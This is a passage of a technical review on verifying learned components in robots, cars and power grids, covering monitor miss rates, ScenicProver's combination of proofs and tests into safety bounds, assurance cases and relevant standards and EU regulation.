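The car remains safe if the set contains the true state and if every action that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the others. The second condition holds for braking, because a car that brakes early enough for an obstacle at 20 metres also stops in time for one at 30. It can fail for steering. In the lane example, suppose the car could be 0.8 metres right of centre or 0.7 metres left. The program selects the position on the right, and the controller steers 0.4 metres left. If the car was on the left, it ends up 1.1 metres from the centre, outside its lane. The correction is therefore safest when all the possible positions lie on the same side.

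Miao and colleagues tested the method in CARLA with three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, 54 combinations in all. The car completed all 54 safely when given the true values. With learned perception, it was safe in all 9 combinations with clear skies and unsafe in all 45 with fog and rain, so perception was responsible for the failures.

Of these 45 cases, the correction rescued all 15 with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and only 6 of 15 with the third. The perception networks were the same throughout, so the rates probably differed because some controllers took the car to positions where the learned sets were less reliable. In new scenarios, the sets contained the true state for 91.2% of the data. In the rescued cases, the corrected car took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

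### When the monitor misses the dangerous cases

Suppose perception breaks its contract in 1 of 1,000 runs and the monitor misses 5% of these violations. Then 1 in 20,000 runs (0.001 × 0.05) contains a violation without an alarm. To conclude that the monitor also makes collisions 20 times rarer, we must assume that it is no more likely to miss a dangerous violation than a harmless one, and that the fallback works whenever there is an alarm.

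For example, suppose heavy rain causes 95% of the violations and low sun causes the other 5%. The monitor detects every violation in rain and none in low sun, so it misses 5% overall. The car drives slowly in rain, and only the violations in low sun lead to collisions. If 1 in 20,000 runs ends in a collision without the monitor, the rate is the same with it. An engineer who multiplied that rate by the 5% miss rate would wrongly expect 1 in 400,000.

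A monitor trained on the same data as the perception network could easily have such a blind spot. If the data include few images with low sun, the network may not learn to recognise cars in glare, and the monitor may not learn that glare causes errors. A monitor that flags unfamiliar images might still catch these cases. It would not help if the data include many such images but the labellers overlooked the cars, because both programs would then learn to treat the road as empty. A separate set of images, like the one used to build the TaxiNet guard, helps only if it includes the missing conditions and correct labels.

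*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that redundant copies remain vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned components. It favours different algorithms or kinds of sensor, which share fewer causes of failure. In the example, a radar could check the camera's reports because low sun does not dazzle a radar.

Engineers should therefore measure the miss rate separately for each cause and give most weight to the causes that lead to accidents. This takes a lot of data. At 1 violation per 1,000 runs, 100,000 runs give about 100 violations, and only about 5 of those would involve low sun.

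### False alarms and machines that cannot simply stop

Even a monitor with a low false alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than real ones. In those 100,000 runs, the monitor detects 95 violations. If it also raises an alarm in 1% of the runs without a violation, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, more than ten for every real one. People tend to ignore or disable such a system. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe was a response to this problem.

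Ruchkin and colleagues treat false alarms as safe and missed alarms as unsafe. This is reasonable for a slow robot in an empty warehouse, but in other systems responding to a false alarm can be dangerous. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may be hit from behind, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. In a power grid, disconnecting can spread the fault. This happened in the Iberian blackout, where overvoltage protection was in effect a simple monitor that responded by disconnecting.

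Machines like these need a fallback that keeps them running at reduced performance. Zheng and colleagues give hovering and restricted speed as examples. A learned voltage controller could fall back on a fixed rule that sets reactive power from the local voltage, with a gain low enough for the stability proof to hold. The fallback must not depend on whatever caused the alarm. If the voltmeter is faulty, a fixed rule that reads it will fail too.

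Many inverters may also switch to their fallback controllers at once, for instance after a faulty software update reaches every inverter in a region. With 20 inverters, each running either its learned controller or its fallback, there are about a million combinations. Engineers don't have to check each one if every inverter satisfies the contract its neighbours rely on, both while running either controller and while switching between them. The original composition proof then covers all the combinations. If the fallback can't meet that contract, perhaps because it supplies less reactive power, engineers have to weaken the contract and prove again that the grid is stable.

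## Combining proofs, tests and supplier guarantees into one figure

Evidence that an emergency brake is safe usually comes in several kinds. Engineers may have proved the controller correct, tested the camera in simulation and bought the radar with a supplier's guarantee of its accuracy. Vin and colleagues imagine a regulator who wants this evidence combined into a single statement that, with z% confidence, the car stays at least x metres behind the car in front in at least y% of cases.

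The probability y is the share of cases in which the car keeps its distance. The confidence z describes how reliable the testing is, since engineers see only a sample of cases and a lucky sample makes the car look safer than it is. At 99% confidence, their method sets the lower bound on y above its true value in at most 1% of uses.

### Components, contracts and three kinds of evidence

Vin and colleagues built ScenicProver to produce such statements. Engineers describe the car's surroundings in Scenic, a language for random traffic scenes, and divide the car into components. Each component declares the data types of its inputs and outputs, of the sensor values it takes from the world, and of the actions it performs there.

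The contracts use linear temporal logic over finite runs. For the brake's safety filter, which can override the ordinary throttle controller, the contract is

□(○d̂ ≤ buffer + 0.1 ⇒ ○throttle = −1)

Whenever the next reported distance is within the buffer plus an allowance for error, the next throttle command has to be full braking.

Engineers can support a contract in three ways. They can simulate random scenes and count how often it holds. They can write a proof in Lean 4, an interactive theorem prover, and the contract gets a probability of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. Or they can assume that the contract holds with a stated probability and confidence, as they might for a supplier's guarantee. The calculation treats an assumed figure exactly like a tested one, but the final report lists the source of each.

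For the simulations, ScenicProver uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard statistical method from 1934. It finds the lowest pass rate that is still compatible with the results at the chosen confidence c. If all n simulations pass, the bound p solves

pⁿ = 1 − c

With 1,000 passes and 99% confidence, p is 0.01^(1/1000), or about 0.9954. The tool fixes the number of simulations in advance, because engineers who stopped when the results looked good would overstate their confidence.

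### Adding up the possible failures

Suppose engineers have shown that perception meets its contract in at least 99.5% of scenes and the brakes meet theirs in at least 99.9%, each with 99% confidence. Perception may fail in 0.5% of scenes and the brakes in 0.1%. At worst, these are different scenes, so at least one of the two fails in up to 0.6%. This is the union bound:

p = p₁ + p₂ − 1 = 0.995 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.994

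The combined statement is correct if both bounds are. If the two sets of tests are independent, the confidence is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Adding a proved contract doesn't change the combined probability or confidence, because both are 1 for a proved contract. Refinement doesn't change them either, because a component that meets the stronger contract in a scene also meets the weaker one there.

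ScenicProver passes most of the contract algebra to Pacti, the tool that computes composed contracts. Where Pacti cannot prove that one contract refines another, engineers can supply a Lean proof.

### Skipping the scenes that a proof covers

Vin and colleagues introduce the weak merge, an operation for a component with two contracts that cover different conditions. The merged contract assumes that at least one of the two assumptions holds, and ensures at least one of the two guarantees. For example, engineers may have proved that perception is accurate in dry weather but only be able to test it in rain. ScenicProver then draws random scenes, counts the dry ones as passed without simulating them, and simulates the rainy ones.

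If the proof covers 70% of scenes, only the remaining 30% need simulation, so a budget of 1,000 simulations is enough for about 3,333 scenes. If no simulation fails, the upper bound on the overall failure rate at 99% confidence falls from 0.46% without the proof to about 0.14% with it.

This saves time only if the program can tell from the start of a scene which contract applies. If rain might begin halfway through, the program has to run the simulation to find out. The proof and any supplier guarantees it relies on also have to apply to the component being tested.

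### The emergency-braking study

The main case study has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The researchers assume that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 if the car ahead is at least 1.8 wide, presumably both in metres, and that the laser is equally accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. A filter passes on the median of the three distances. If the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the camera's reading. With readings of 39.95, 40.05 and 70 metres, the median is 40.05.

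The researchers proved this property of the median in Lean, along with the safety filter's contract. They also proved that the component contracts together keep the car more than 5 metres from the one ahead. They wrote that last proof by hand because it involves both products of variables and rounding, and no algorithm can decide all such problems. They assumed that the speedometer is exact and that the brakes meet their contract in at least 99% of scenes, with 99.9% confidence. A team would need 688 tests without a failure to establish the assumption about the brakes for real ones.

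They then ran two eight-hour analyses. One tested perception in all kinds of scenes, while the other used the weak merge to skip scenes in which both sensor guarantees apply, about 35% of the total.

| | All scenes tested | Guaranteed scenes skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a result | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Scenes passed without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Scenes in which perception broke its contract | 220 | 197 |
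| Measured pass rate for perception | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound for perception (99.9% confidence) | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the whole car (99.8% confidence) | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row follows from the union bound, with 1 percentage point subtracted for the brakes. According to Vin and colleagues, the second method gave a better bound after 15 minutes than the first did after eight hours.

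Most of this gain comes from assuming that perception never fails in the skipped scenes, and little comes from the extra simulations. Even with unlimited testing, the first analysis could not exceed about 92.9%, which is its measured pass rate minus the percentage point deducted for the brakes. The second would approach 95.4%.

The published counts cast some doubt on that assumption. Both analyses estimate how often perception meets the same contract in the same random scenes. The second analysis gives a lower bound of 95.59%. If that were the true rate, the first analysis should have found about 158 failures, but it found 220, too many to be explained by chance. The second analysis measured a failure rate of 5.4% in scenes without guarantees. At that rate, and with no failures elsewhere, the first analysis would have found only about 130. The other 90 or so seem to have occurred in scenes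 where the guarantees were supposed to apply, a failure rate of about 7% in those scenes. The simulated sensors may not quite have met the guarantees that the proof assumes for them, though the counts alone cannot establish the cause. Simulating even 100 of the skipped scenes would almost certainly have exposed a failure rate this high.

The first analysis, described as testing the car "as a monolith", tests only perception as a single unit and still uses the controller's proof and the assumption about the brakes. A direct test of the car would count as failures only the scenes in which it came within 5 metres of the car ahead. Many perception errors slightly above 0.1 metres would not bring it that close. If none of the 3,594 simulations had ended too close, a direct test would have supported a figure of about 99.8% at 99.9% confidence, which is much better than either analysis. But the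 team would have to repeat the whole test after changing any component.

### What the study simplifies

Each simulated sensor reports the true distance plus an error. The "camera" error is a little random noise, so the study includes no images or neural network. The radar's failures always make the distance too long, and the laser's always make it too short. When both fail, the camera's reading is therefore the middle one, which the median filter selects. Two real sensors could err in the same direction, and the filter would then select a wrong reading even if the camera were accurate.

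The top-level contract assumes that the car starts from a standstill, outside the buffer distance, and that neither car's speed exceeds 5.4. The contract gives no unit, but 5.4 metres per second would be about 19 km/h. The result applies to simulated scenes of limited length, so it is not a failure rate per kilometre. Vin and colleagues state that the verification is sound for the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

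Even in the simulation, a bound of 94.59% means the car could get too close in one scene in 18. That would be unacceptable for a real brake, but the study was designed to demonstrate the method.

### A drone in the wind

The second case study is a quadrotor that flies along a wall in a simulator. It must never come too close to the wall or the floor, and must move closer whenever it is far from either.

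The drone estimates its position by satellite navigation and by a camera combined with motion sensors. Satellite reception can be poor, and strong wind tilts the drone, making the camera lose track of features on the ground. For each surface, a filter takes the median of the two distance estimates and its own previous output, which limits the effect of a single bad reading.

The researchers assumed guarantees for both estimators in their rated conditions and for the drone's response to commands. They proved that the filter and the controllers meet their contracts. The proofs covered 53% of scenes, so the researchers ran all their simulations on the other 47%. After eight hours the bound was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing the whole drone in all scenes, both at 99.9% confidence. With the proofs, the bound was 99.64% after four hours.

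This baseline tests the complete system, so the comparison is fairer than the one for the car. The gain is also about what the weak merge should produce. The merge should reduce the baseline's possible failure rate of 0.39% to 47% of that value, or 0.18%, and the reported bound allows 0.19%. As in the braking study, the simulated sensors add errors to true values.

The Lean proofs for the car took significant time to write by hand. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver still generated the theorems from the contracts, and Lean checked the proofs.

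### Shared weather and shared training data

ScenicProver's rules assume that all pieces of evidence are independent. Taken literally, this assumption has very little effect on the combined confidence. If two bounds each have 99% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2%, however the tests are related. The combined confidence is therefore at least 98% without the assumption, compared with 98.01% with it.

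The assumption can easily fail, because ScenicProver lets engineers use each simulation as evidence for several contracts. In that case, they can add the chances of error, as above, or count the simulations in which all the contracts held and compute one bound from that count.

Errors that all the tests share are a more serious problem, because a statistical confidence level accounts only for bad luck in drawing the sample. If a simulator's rain is too light, the tests will overstate the reliability of both the camera and the laser, and running more simulations will not correct the error. Similarly, if developers retrain a network on the scenes it failed and then test it on the same scenes, the new pass rate is weak evidence of how it will perform on other scenes.

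The union bound also requires both probabilities to refer to the same mix of scenes. Suppose brakes fall short of their contract in 0.1% of dry stops and 5% of wet ones. A supplier who does 2% of its tests on wet roads will measure a failure rate of about 0.2%. In a place where 30% of stops are on wet roads, the rate is almost 1.6%. Both figures are correct, but an engineer who uses the supplier's figure there will get a bound on the failure probability that is too low.

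The union bound remains valid when component failures are linked, as when rain affects the camera and the brakes together, because it already allows for the worst combination of failures. Independence matters when safety depends on only one of several components working, as with the redundant sensors discussed earlier. Suppose two cameras each misjudge the heading as often as TaxiNet did in the tests by Watson and colleagues, in 8.75% of bright images and 46.13% of dark ones. If half the images are dark, each camera is wrong 27.4% of the time. Multiplying these averages suggests that both are wrong together in 7.5% of cases, which is too low because the cameras share the same lighting. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, the correct figure is 11%. If the two networks learned the same mistakes from the same training data, the second camera might not reduce the error rate at all,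 leaving it at 27.4%.

### Stochastic contracts

Researchers put probabilities into contracts long before ScenicProver. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) keeps the assumption and the guarantee as ordinary sets of behaviours and attaches a probability distribution to some of the inputs. A component satisfies the contract "with level β" if, with probability at least β, the random inputs take values that allow it to meet its guarantee whatever the values of the other inputs. For example, a manufacturer can tell a supplier how often it rains and ask for a sensor that works in at least 90% of runs.

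When two components satisfy their contracts with levels β₁ and β₂, the composed system satisfies the composed contract with level β₁β₂. This rule requires the two contracts to have separate, independent random inputs. If rain is a random input of both the camera's contract and the brakes', engineers cannot compose them under this theory. If one component controls a random input of the other's contract, engineers have to add a "wrapper" before composing the contracts. The wrapper chooses freely between the random value and the controlled one, so the analysis has to cover both.

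For two reliable components, the product rule gives almost the same figure as the union bound. With reliabilities of 0.995 and 0.999, the product rule gives 0.994005 and the union bound gives 0.994. The union bound is usually the better choice because it also holds when failures may not be independent, such as when both components are exposed to the same weather.

Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, put the probability inside the assumptions and guarantees. A guarantee might be

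□[0, 5] P(error ≤ 2 metres) ≥ 0.99

This means that at each moment in a five-second period, the error has at least a 99% probability of being within 2 metres. If there are 20 readings a second and their errors are independent, the share of periods in which the error stays within 2 metres throughout could be as low as about 37%. A regulator who asks about whole trips needs a statement about whole periods, which ScenicProver provides.

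The advantage of the 2017 approach is that a contract either holds or does not, so the usual rules for refinement and composition apply unchanged. Engineers can also use the contract to design a controller. Li and colleagues translate the design problem into an optimisation program and apply it to electric power distribution in aircraft, among other examples. Their algorithms need a linear model of the system and a known description of its random disturbances. Even then, many of the probabilities have no exact formula, so the algorithms use conservative approximations. If the conservative version of a contract has a solution, the contract is consistent, but if it has none, the contract may still be consistent. For a camera network, the main obstacle would be that nobody knows the distribution of its errors.

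Nuzzo has since used stochastic contracts to divide a failure allowance between the sensing and planning parts of a vehicle. His project uses Bayesian networks to calculate confidence in the resulting safety argument. These networks can explicitly represent a common cause such as rain, but the calculated confidence is only as accurate as the probabilities engineers supply for that cause.

### As the number of modules grows

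The union bound subtracts every module's possible failures from the total. The table shows the result if each module meets its contract in at least 99.9% of scenes, with 99% confidence:

| Modules | Union bound | If failures are independent | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 90% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 90.5% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 0.004% |

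The confidence becomes useless before the probability does, but it is easy to improve. A module that passes every test needs only twice as many tests to raise its confidence from 99% to 99.99%, and 100 modules at 99.99% have a combined confidence of 99%.

Showing a lower failure rate takes more simulations. To show that a whole system works in 99% of scenes, at 99% confidence, engineers need 459 simulations without a failure. If they split the system into 100 modules and test each separately, they have to show that each module works in 99.99% of scenes, at 99.99% confidence. That takes about 92,000 simulations per module without a failure, or 9.2 million in total. Retesting one module after a change therefore takes about 200 times as many simulations as retesting the whole system.

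Splitting a system therefore reduces testing only if engineers can prove most of the contracts. In the braking study, perception was the only component that had to be simulated. Engineers can also give most of the failure allowance to the modules that are hardest to test. If the brakes are allowed to fail in 0.1% of scenes and perception in 0.9%, the system works in 99%, and perception, the learned module, needs far fewer tests than the brakes.

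## Presenting the case to a regulator and keeping it valid

A regulator deciding whether to approve a robot needs to see why the proofs, tests and supplier guarantees together show that it is safe. Developers present that reasoning in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with one claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

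### A claim tree for a warehouse robot

A contract fits easily into this structure. Its guarantee is a claim about one module, and its assumption is a claim that somebody else has to support. A case for the warehouse robot that Damera and colleagues studied might look like this, with invented figures for the speeds, the brakes and the braking threshold:

- While moving, the robot stays at least 0.40 metres from every worker, on a dry floor where workers walk at up to 1 m/s.
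  - Claim 1: The module contracts together imply this. *Evidence: a machine-checked proof.*
  - Claim 2: Each module meets its contract.
    - Perception overstates distances by at most 0.30 metres, and its data are at most 0.4 seconds old when the brakes take hold, provided the robot turns at no more than 0.8 radians per second. *Evidence: tests in each kind of lighting.*
    - The controller keeps to that turning limit and to 0.5 m/s, and brakes whenever the reported distance is below 2 metres. *Evidence: a proof about the controller.*
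    - The brakes slow the robot by at least 1 m/s² on a dry floor. *Evidence: the supplier's guarantee and a brake test.*
  - Claim 3: The assumptions hold in this warehouse. *Evidence: floor inspections, measured walking speeds and monitor logs.*

The proof of claim 1 is a sum of distances. As calculated earlier, the required clearance, the perception error and the age of the data account for 1.3 metres. Braking takes half a second, in which the robot moves 0.125 metres and the worker moves 0.5 metres. The total is 1.925 metres, just under the 2-metre threshold.

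ScenicProver can generate a case of this kind from its contracts and put a single figure at the top. Zheng and colleagues warn against reducing a case to one confidence score, because proofs, test statistics and field observations differ in strength and depend on different assumptions. They want the case to show these dependencies so that a reader can see which claims fail if a given assumption is false.

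### What published guarantees assume

Claim 3 often gets the least attention. The survey of 104 papers by Li and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows what researchers tend to assume. It covers work published between 2014 and 2024, but leaves out papers without a clear guarantee and those too similar to others in the collection. Li and colleagues gave each of the 423 assumptions, stated or implied, one or more labels, 637 in all:

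| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The model: its simplifications, its accuracy, and properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| Outside influences: surroundings, people, faults, and tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| The physical system: its motion, actuator limits, starting states and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensors and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, making up 27% of the guarantee labels. A robot's safety guarantee usually depends on what the robot can sense, yet only about 54 of the 637 labels concern sensing or perception. Li and colleagues conclude that many papers take accurate sensing for granted.

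The true share may be somewhat higher. According to the survey, its broad label for model simplifications may have absorbed some assumptions about sensors, and its search probably favoured work on modelling and verification. Some of the surveyed papers may also have left out assumptions to save space. The survey does not count how many of the assumptions anyone tested, so it cannot show how often the guarantees would hold on a real machine.

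### Questions for a reviewer

These findings suggest several questions about any case that relies on a proof:

1. **From which starting states does the guarantee hold?** Li and colleagues found that many safety guarantees cover only a declared set. The robot's proof, for example, does not cover someone switching it from manual to automatic control while it is driving towards a worker a metre away.
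2. **What does the proof assume about the sensors?** The case should give limits for noise, delay and lost readings, and a minimum detection rate for people. The survey cites one paper that does this well, by allowing at most *k* missing measurements in any *m* in a row.
3. **Which properties of the neural network does it use?** These might include a limit on how fast the output can change, or a calibration error. If the case doesn't name them, nobody can tell whether the guarantee survives retraining.
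4. **Which outside tools and data have to be right?** A tenth of the labels concerned things like simulators, risk maps and pre-trained networks.
5. **What is random, and how much risk remains?** A fixed error bound can hide the chance that an error exceeds it.
6. **Who tested each assumption, where and when?**

For the fifth question, Li and colleagues recommend a standard form:

Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

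As in ScenicProver's results, the inner figure is the probability that the guarantee holds on a trip, and the outer figure is the confidence in that probability, based on the collected data. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, the guarantee holds on at least 99% of trips, with 95% confidence.

### Rules for road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers road-vehicle hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed chip. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both to AI.

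ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for one set of detailed requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore sets out principles from which each project builds its own assurance argument. A formal proof could presumably form part of that argument, if the team can explain why the proved property matters for the vehicle. The document also has clauses on confidence in software tools, periodic re-evaluation of the argument, and approval after retraining. The ISO draft of August 2024 included an example argument for supervised learning, with supporting arguments for individual assumptions, inferences and pieces of evidence. In February 2026, ISO marked the published version for revision.

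UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, focuses assessment mainly on the assurance case. It lists topics the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it prescribes no particular technology or test. Developers can include proofs as long as they also justify the models and tools the proofs rely on.

### Rules for industry, aviation and the EU market

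IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. Its current second edition lists formal proof among the techniques for verifying software. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition, which will address AI directly.

According to the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the new edition will apply to AI software in "class I", for which existing safety standards are adequate. It will apply to class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft covers only the hardware that runs the software. A large camera network would probably be harder to place in the first two classes than a small controller with a complete specification. ISO/IEC TS 22440 was still in progress this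 spring, and the comment period for a draft of its third part, on examples, closed on 11 April.

One option in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) avoids much of this difficulty by using a conventional safety function to protect equipment that an AI system controls, as in the Simplex architecture. Developers can then certify the safety function by established methods, as long as it does not depend on a learned perception module.

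Aviation engineers traditionally trace software back to written requirements, but machine learning infers functions from data, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Aviation has accepted formal evidence for conventional software since 2011, when the supplement DO-333 set out how proofs can replace some tests. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing guidelines for learned software, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the two standards bodies aimed to publish them in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while a EUROCAE list gave a target of 31 December 2026. The European regulator, EASA, issued a concept paper in 2024 for machine learning that assists or works alongside a human. It treats formal methods as one possible way to verify a network.

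Two EU laws directly affect robots and infrastructure. The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. A formal proof could support the documentation, though neither law requires one.

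The AI Act's introduction describes these safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a program that monitors water pressure. A learned voltage controller that the grid needs for normal operation might therefore fall outside this category, even though a fault in it could cause a blackout. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for critical infrastructure and from August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

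### Guidance for operators of critical infrastructure

Operators can already use CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies from six countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The guidance is voluntary and has four principles:

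1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, or whether an established technology would do.
3. Set up governance and assurance, with clear roles and thorough testing.
4. Build oversight and fail-safe practices into the system.

CISA recommends an inventory of all AI components, logs of their inputs and outputs, and a human in the loop for critical decisions. It advises operators to limit AI that actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before anyone notices. The Iberian grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts in about 78 seconds, which leaves little time for a person to understand a fault and approve a response. For control loops that must respond this fast, automatic safety thresholds, which CISA also recommends, are likely to give better protection than human approval.

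The fail-safe for any process that uses AI is a return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set the thresholds for switching back in advance and update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways the AI could fail. They also need staff who can still run the plant by hand, and CISA suggests training these staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

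CISA is most definite about large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. It says they are typically used in business networks, possibly on data exported from the plant. It also prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. Such designs restrict the interface itself. An AI system that cannot send commands to a pump needs no contract for those commands, although its advice can still mislead an operator.

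### What to redo after a change

If the developers retrain the warehouse robot's perception network, the proofs of claim 1 and of the controller remain valid as long as the new network meets the old contract. The developers must still repeat the perception tests, because results for the old network provide little evidence about the new one. They must also recalibrate any monitor tuned to the old network's errors.

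A more accurate network can still fail the old contract. Suppose the new network overstates distances by at most 0.20 metres instead of 0.30, but its data are up to 0.6 seconds old. The robot now needs to start braking at a reported distance of 2.125 metres, so the threshold of 2 metres is too short. The developers have to write a new contract for perception, raise the threshold and repeat the proof of claim 1.

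The developers may also have to repeat the perception tests after changing the controller, if the new version takes the robot to places where nobody tested the network.

Widening the operating conditions affects the whole case. Suppose the warehouse starts to let workers ride scooters at 2 m/s. No module has changed, but the required distance rises to 2.825 metres. The developers have to recheck every assumption before they can repeat the proof with the new figures. They have to check, for example, that the network recognises a person on a scooter and that its data still arrive in time when several scooters are in view.

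Zheng and colleagues propose continuous assurance cases, in which evidence from operation can strengthen, weaken or overturn existing claims. For example, a change in the data might leave a robot safe but invalidate the calibration of a monitor's threshold. They consider rules for updating the case essential, but these rules still have to be developed.

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning in service, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A contract would precisely describe such changes in advance, because it states what every future version of the network must guarantee.

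### When a supplier's guarantee proves false

If the robot's brakes turn out to slow it by only 0.5 m/s², the required distance is 2.55 metres and the claim at the top of the tree no longer has support. The operator can raise the threshold to 2.6 metres immediately, before anyone has decided who is to blame.

The contract helps to settle who is at fault. If the floor was dry, the brakes did not meet their guarantee and the fault lies with the supplier's part. If the floor was wet, the guarantee did not apply, and whoever was responsible for keeping it dry has to explain why it was not. This works only if someone recorded the state of the floor, which is one reason to log assumptions as well as outputs.

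This identifies the technical fault, but legal liability depends on the law and the commercial agreements between the companies. CISA advises operators to define roles with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and the system integrator beforehand, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. It recommends agreements that require vendors to explain the AI features in their products, and says vendors should report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. It also wants operators to be able to switch such features off. CISA holds that humans remain responsible for functional safety, but it does not say who should pay for an accident.

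Under the AI Act, a company that sells a high-risk system under its own name has the provider's duties even if a faulty component came from someone else. It also needs a written agreement with the component's supplier about the information, technical access and help that the supplier will provide. That agreement could sensibly include the component's assumptions and guarantees, with the evidence for them.
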